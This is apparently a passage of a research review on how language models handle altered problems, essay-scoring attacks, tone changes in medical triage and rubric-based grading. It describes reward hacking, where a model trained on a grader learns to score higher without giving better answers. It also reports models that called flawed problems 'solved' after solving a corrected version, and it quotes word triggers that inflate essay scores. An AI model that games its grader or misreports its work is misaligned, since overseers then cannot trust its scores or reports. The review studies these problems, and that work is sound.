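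*ReverseMath* (2026) reports that models answering altered mathematics problems repeated the original answers more often when the problems came from older sets. Models are more likely to have seen the older sets in training, but the sets also differ in difficulty. In one example, a model correctly worked out that the answer to an altered problem was −1, then objected that a number of feet can't be negative and changed its answer to 20, the original one. It got 20 by writing that 100 − 1 is 20. The model seems to have presumed an error in the question, but the 20 can't have come from the calculation and may have been remembered from training.

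Models treat unexpected words as typing errors. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), a program secretly replaced "the" with an odd word in a model's reply while the model was writing it. When "doormat" appeared in a Qwen2.5 model's reply about the English alphabet, the model wrote that this seemed to be a typo and that the user had probably meant "English alphabet", then continued. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes reasoning models that replace unusual instructions with more conventional ones.

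Yang and Wang provide the strongest evidence for this explanation. In 11 of the 12 misses by the three recent models, the reply pointed out the fault, solved a corrected problem and still reported the original as "solved". One problem describes a loaded beam on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads must lift the left end by 3.49 mm, which matches the gauge reading in the valid version. In the faulty version, the reading puts this end 2.84 mm lower. Fable 5.1 called the reading inconsistent, set it aside and gave the solution for a lifted beam. Memory of the particular problem is an unlikely cause of these misses because Yang and Wang generated the problems for their test.

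The same explanation doesn't fit every model. In 14 of the 30 impossible problems, Sonnet 5 made a calculation that should have exposed the fault but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In the beam problem, it took the gauge reading as proof that the end had stayed down. That is a mistake in reasoning, with no sign that the model relied on recall or presumed a slip in the problem.

Whether a model is wrong to treat a changed word as a slip depends on the text, because a careful reader, whose answer sets the true label, also corrects obvious slips. *LANTERN* (2026) includes a prompt that asks for a reply "in all lowercase letters" and adds that no capital letters are allowed. The edit changes "capital" to "lowercase" in the second instruction only, and the new expected answer is in capitals. But the edited prompt contradicts itself, and many people would still write in lowercase.

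Ismailov and Asanova's flips can create the same conflict. If a function is called "maxProfit" and the description asks for the minimum, either word could be the mistake. Hiding the name made programs less likely to pass the old tests, but this result doesn't show which explanation is right, because hiding the name removes both a reminder of the familiar problem and a reason to suspect a mistake.

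### An experiment to separate the two

A suitable experiment would independently vary whether the model could have seen the problem in training and whether the changed word could be a mistake. Testers could take well-known problems and write an unpublished counterpart to each, with the same structure and difficulty. They would then change one word in every problem so that the answer changes. In half of the prompts, the rest of the text would still fit the old word, while in the other half, the function name and examples would fit the new word, and a sentence such as "The minimum is intended" would confirm it.

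The two explanations predict different rates of old answers:

| Problem | Rest of the prompt | If models recall the old answer | If models presume a slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | Fits the old word | High | High |
| Well known | Confirms the new word | High | Low |
| Unpublished | Fits the old word | Low | High |
| Unpublished | Confirms the new word | Low | Low |

The two middle rows are decisive. The two causes may also work together, since a model that recognises a famous problem has more reason to treat an odd word in it as a mistake.

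The confirming sentence also draws attention to the changed word, so it would help even a model that had merely overlooked the word. Another group of prompts could ask the model to copy out the task before solving it, without confirming anything. If copying alone removed the old answers, overlooking the word would be the more likely cause. Testers would also need to score the answers against the new task and show that each model can solve it in an unfamiliar form, so that they don't mistake an inability to solve the task for recall of the old answer.

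Yang and Wang tried a related change when they retested four models from one company, replacing the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the type of fault and a reason. Three of the four rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, which suggests that the original reply format had kept the models from reporting some of the faults they detected. But three of the four also solved fewer of the valid problems, so an experiment that asks models to report errors also needs to include unaltered problems.

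## Systems that score essays, advise patients and grade answers

An overlooked word matters more when someone acts on a model's answer. A school may use a model's score to decide whether a student passes, and a patient may stay at home because of a model's advice.

Many of these systems give scores instead of labels, so both errors are a matter of degree. Suppose careful raters would take 5 points off an essay after an edit. A system that takes off 15 points is over-sensitive, and one that takes off none is under-sensitive. To measure either error, testers need to know how people respond to the same edit.

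### Essays with words removed, shuffled or added

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, tested three non-commercial research models for over-sensitivity and under-sensitivity. Two of the models, SkipFlow and MANN, came from earlier papers, and the team built the third from BERT. The essays came from ASAP, a public collection of high school students' answers to eight questions. Two people had scored each essay.

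The team estimated how much each word contributed to an essay's score, using the method that Mudrakarta and colleagues had applied to questions, and then deleted the words that contributed least. With a quarter of the words deleted, the BERT model kept at least 95% of its original agreement with the human scores. For MANN, deleting 40% of the words changed the scores by less than 1%.

Putting the sentences in random order changed the scores by 10% for SkipFlow, 3% for BERT and 2% for MANN, and about half of the scores that changed went up. In one test, the team kept only 40% of an essay's words and shuffled them. SkipFlow's score rose from 25 to 26 out of 30, BERT's rose from 4 to 5, and MANN's fell from 16 to 15. These one-point changes were much smaller than the differences between the models' scores for the original essay.

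To find over-sensitivity, a program searched for three words that would change the score of almost any essay. It started from "the the the" and used the model's internal values to choose better replacements. One of the most effective additions, "loyalty gratitude friendship", raised SkipFlow's score for every essay on one question, by an average of half the scale. Another, "grandkids auditory auditory", lowered 97% of its scores on a different question, by an average of 30% of the scale. Across the five questions with published results, three added words raised between 41% and 100% of the scores, depending on the model and the question.

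Singla and colleagues attribute both over-sensitivity and under-sensitivity to the models' reliance on individual words, regardless of context. A word's contribution to the score hardly changed when its sentence was moved. Deleting words that add nothing to the score, or shuffling the rest, therefore has little effect on the score. But a rare word can change the score a lot if it appeared mostly in high-scoring or low-scoring essays during training.

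Two language-testing experts compared 50 altered essays of each kind with the originals. They agreed that deletions, shuffling and false statements should lower the score, and said the same of 78% of the essays with replaced words. They recommended a small reduction for the three-word additions, so a score that rose by half the scale should have fallen slightly instead. But the experts didn't give new scores, so we don't know how far the models' scores should have fallen.

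The team also ran a small trial with a language-testing company, in which 23 people tried to fool the scoring system it was using. The published results cover how well new detection programs caught these attempts, but not how often the system gave a wrong score, so they don't show how common either error was in commercial products.

### Essay scoring by large language models

A newer commercial system did much better. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a system built by their own employer, Acuity Insights. It uses GPT-5 models to look for signs of skills such as teamwork in short written answers, then turns these into a score from 1 to 5. They edited 545 answers:

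| Edit | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Description of the scenario added | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence about being respectful added | 3.28 |
| 30% of characters altered | 2.98 |
| 50% of characters altered | 1.70 |

An earlier study of a scoring system without a large language model had found that repeating an essay raised its score by 0.93 on a six-point scale. In Walsh and Ivan's test, repetition lowered the score slightly. Their system also gave much lower scores to answers that had been moved to the wrong question, so its stability under other edits was not just a general insensitivity to changes. These results are averages, so changes in individual scores may have cancelled out.

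Whether a score should stay stable when an answer is edited depends on what the test is for. Acuity's test doesn't measure spelling, so a stable score for a badly misspelled answer is correct. In a language exam, the same stability would be under-sensitivity.

Models can also be sensitive to the wording of the scoring instructions. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 Brazilian essays, and 11 of them also scored 1,400 English essays from the ASAP dataset. When Sunkavalli reworded the instructions, the models' order from harshest to most lenient stayed almost the same in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56).

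*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) reports that paraphrasing students' short answers hardly affected a model's grading, while replacing words with synonyms did more harm than any other edit. In the two failures the team examined, the model had marked the answer wrong after a swap that changed its meaning or broke its grammar, so a lower mark may have been fair. Synonym-based attacks on classifiers have the same problem.

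### Patients who write in a different tone

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) includes people's answers to the edited texts, which most of these studies lack. Ten physicians and five language models were asked three yes-or-no questions about each patient: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether the patient should see a clinician, and whether the patient needs a test, a referral or another medical resource.

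GPT-4o rewrote the cases in four ways. One version swapped the patient's gender and another removed it, in cases where gender was medically irrelevant. A "colourful" version added mild emphasis, such as "really", and an "uncertain" version added hedges, such as "maybe". These two changes of tone were made only to posts from a medical forum on Reddit and messages from cancer patients.

Three physicians read each version, and none saw two versions of the same case. The majority answer on the original counted as correct for all versions. On the originals, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. Colourful language then lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points. But it also lowered the physicians' accuracy, as the results for the Reddit posts show:

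| | Original | Colourful | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1% | 83.1% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 79.8% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.1% | 80.8% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 85.8% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 73.2% | 61.2% | 61.4% |
| MedGemma 27B | 69.5% | 64.2% | 67.9% |

A fairer measure subtracts the physicians' loss from the model's:

extra loss = (model's loss of accuracy) − (physicians' loss of accuracy)

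For colourful Reddit posts, GPT-4o loses 10.1 points and physicians lose 5.0, so GPT-4o's extra loss is about 5 points. Llama's extra loss is only 0.3 points for colourful posts but 4.4 for uncertain ones. Without the physicians' figures, Llama would seem to have a problem with colourful language, even though its loss is hardly larger than theirs.

Some reaction to tone may be reasonable. A patient who writes that something "really" hurts may be in more pain, and a doctor could sensibly suggest a visit. A model that never reacted to tone would miss this, so zero is not always the right target. The physicians' loss is not necessarily the right target either, because doctors also make mistakes. *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) notes that the way a case is presented can mislead clinicians too, though their training includes safeguards such as examining and reassessing the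 patient.

The physicians' loss is probably also somewhat overstated. The physicians who read an original case set its correct answer by their own votes, which raised their measured accuracy. Physicians who read the rewritten versions had no such advantage, so some of the five points would have appeared even without the edits. GPT-4o's extra loss may therefore be larger than five points.

Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis without the cases where the physicians' majority answer had changed. On the rest, GPT-4o still lost an average of 5.4 points over the three questions when the language was made colourful, while the physicians gained 0.9. Keeping only these cases almost guarantees that the physicians look stable, but it removes many edits that may have changed the correct answer. Across all four kinds of rewriting, the losses on these cases were 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 3.5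 for Llama, 13.0 for Qwen, 14.2 for DeepSeek and 1.3 for MedGemma.

MedGemma, a medical model from Google, was therefore the most stable model, but it was also the least accurate on the original cases, at 74.2%. A model that always gave the more common answer to each question would have been right 83.8% to 85.5% of the time and would never have changed its answer.

The study had no neutral rewording for comparison, so part of the loss may come from the rewriting itself and not from the tone. All five models were also well behind the best available when the study appeared.

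Models can react even to text that adds no information. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), researchers added either repeated evidence or irrelevant text to medical cases. The models' next responses differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. It is hard to say how much of this was unusual without physicians' responses to the same additions.

### When a new detail changes the diagnosis

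A patient's message can also change in ways that should alter the advice. Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026), in *MamaBench*, tested this with 217 pairs of cases in pregnancy and child health. Three medical specialists wrote each case as a patient or parent might describe it, then changed as few details as possible to make a different diagnosis correct. They might replace a symptom, for example, or change how long it had lasted. The main measure is:

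failure rate = (pairs with only the original right) ÷ (pairs with the original right)

The rate was 25.6% for GPT-5.4, 25.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50.4% for GLM-5. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed 77% to 82% of the original cases correctly, but got only about 58% to 61% of the pairs fully right.

Adewuyi and colleagues describe the problem as clinging to the first diagnosis, but their measure counts any wrong diagnosis of the altered case. GPT-4o, which could look up medical references, diagnosed 64% of the altered cases correctly both when it had got the original right (107 of 167) and when it had got the original wrong (32 of 50). We would expect this if the altered cases were simply difficult, though some of the errors may still have been repeated diagnoses. Results from physicians who hadn't written the cases would help to show how difficult they were.

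### Models that grade other models' answers

*MamaBench* used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade diagnoses as right or wrong. A model that grades answers usually uses a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet.

Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, in *RubricRobustness*, checked whether a model's grades fall when an answer gets worse. They used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and WildBench, which covers general questions. They damaged a growing share of the sentences in answers that a model had already graded, by reversing their meaning, deleting them or adding irrelevant ones.

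Grades fell sharply when edits reversed the meaning of sentences. As the share of altered sentences grew, the grade fell with a slope of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant text had much less effect, and often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the grade fell by a quarter.

The purpose of the grade determines whether the small penalty for padding is an error. A padded answer still meets a rubric that only requires certain facts, but a patient looking for advice would probably find it worse than the original. Sharma and colleagues think the grade should fall, but their summary of the results gives no human grades for the damaged answers, so the right size of the penalty is unknown.

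All three edits are also meant to make the answer worse, so the test can't reveal over-sensitivity. *Beyond Agreement* (2024) describes a more balanced design for essays, which corrects errors in some versions and adds them in others, so a good grader has to raise some scores and lower others.

Graders seem to have more trouble when the change is in the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) sampled 1,000 HealthBench conversations and used a small model to reverse a criterion for each, leaving the answer unchanged. The grader reversed its verdict as expected in only 16.8% of pairs when the answers came from a Gemma model and 32.2% when they came from a Llama model.

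The team checked by hand that the criteria had been reversed, but some unchanged verdicts could still be right. Suppose a criterion changes from "recommends seeing a doctor" to "advises against seeing a doctor". An answer that doesn't mention doctors correctly fails both. The true rate of under-sensitivity may therefore be lower than the 67.8% to 83.2% of pairs in which the verdict didn't reverse as expected.

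### What each error costs

The same two errors have different consequences in the three settings:

| Setting | Over-sensitivity | Under-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Essay scoring | Equally good essays get different marks, and students can gain marks with a few added words | Disorganised or meaningless essays keep good marks |
| Medical advice | A patient's tone leads to unnecessary care or prevents necessary care | A new symptom doesn't change the diagnosis |
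| Grading of answers | Small differences in wording change which model ranks first | False or padded answers keep good grades |

An error in essay scoring matters more if students can exploit it. Few students would ordinarily write "loyalty gratitude friendship", so the phrase would have little effect on an average over ordinary essays. Once students learn that it adds marks, many will use it. Patients seldom experiment with wording in this way, so the average effect of ordinary changes in tone matters more for medical advice.

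In medicine, too, over-sensitivity can lead models to recommend too much care or too little. In one case from the triage study, when a patient described stomach pain more hesitantly, all five models began to recommend tests or referrals that the physicians thought unnecessary. In another, when a cancer patient wrote "some difficulty swallowing" instead of "difficulty swallowing", four of the five models stopped recommending a visit and further tests, although the physicians still wanted both.

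A system that changes fewer answers isn't necessarily better. In an invented example, harmless rewording makes system P wrongly send 10 of 100 patients to a clinic and system Q wrongly keep 4 of 100 at home. P has the higher flip rate (10% versus 4%), but if a missed visit does five times as much harm as an unnecessary one, P's errors do 10 units of harm and Q's do 20. Averaging each system's over-sensitivity with its under-sensitivity wouldn't solve this, because the average doesn't reflect the direction of the changes either.

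A single figure for agreement with human graders can be just as misleading. In Sunkavalli's test on the Brazilian essays, the models' scores correlated similarly with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and most lenient models differed by an average of 219 points on a scale of 1,000. Replacing a model with a newer version shifted scores by up to 133 points. A uniform shift doesn't change the order of applicants if one model scores them all, but it can fail students who deserved to pass if the pass mark is fixed. In the worst case Sunkavalli examined, adjusting a model's scores to match a sample of human-scored essays reduced the share of wrong fails from 56% to 10%.

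When developers train a model on a grader's scores, the grader's weaknesses can affect every answer the model later gives. The model may learn to score higher without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if the grader doesn't lower scores for padding, training won't discourage it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train a model with one grader and evaluate it with three others from different model families. This can expose weaknesses specific to the first grader, but not those that all four share. Training graders on both harmless and harmful edits, as Crome does for reward models, is one way to reduce shared weaknesses.
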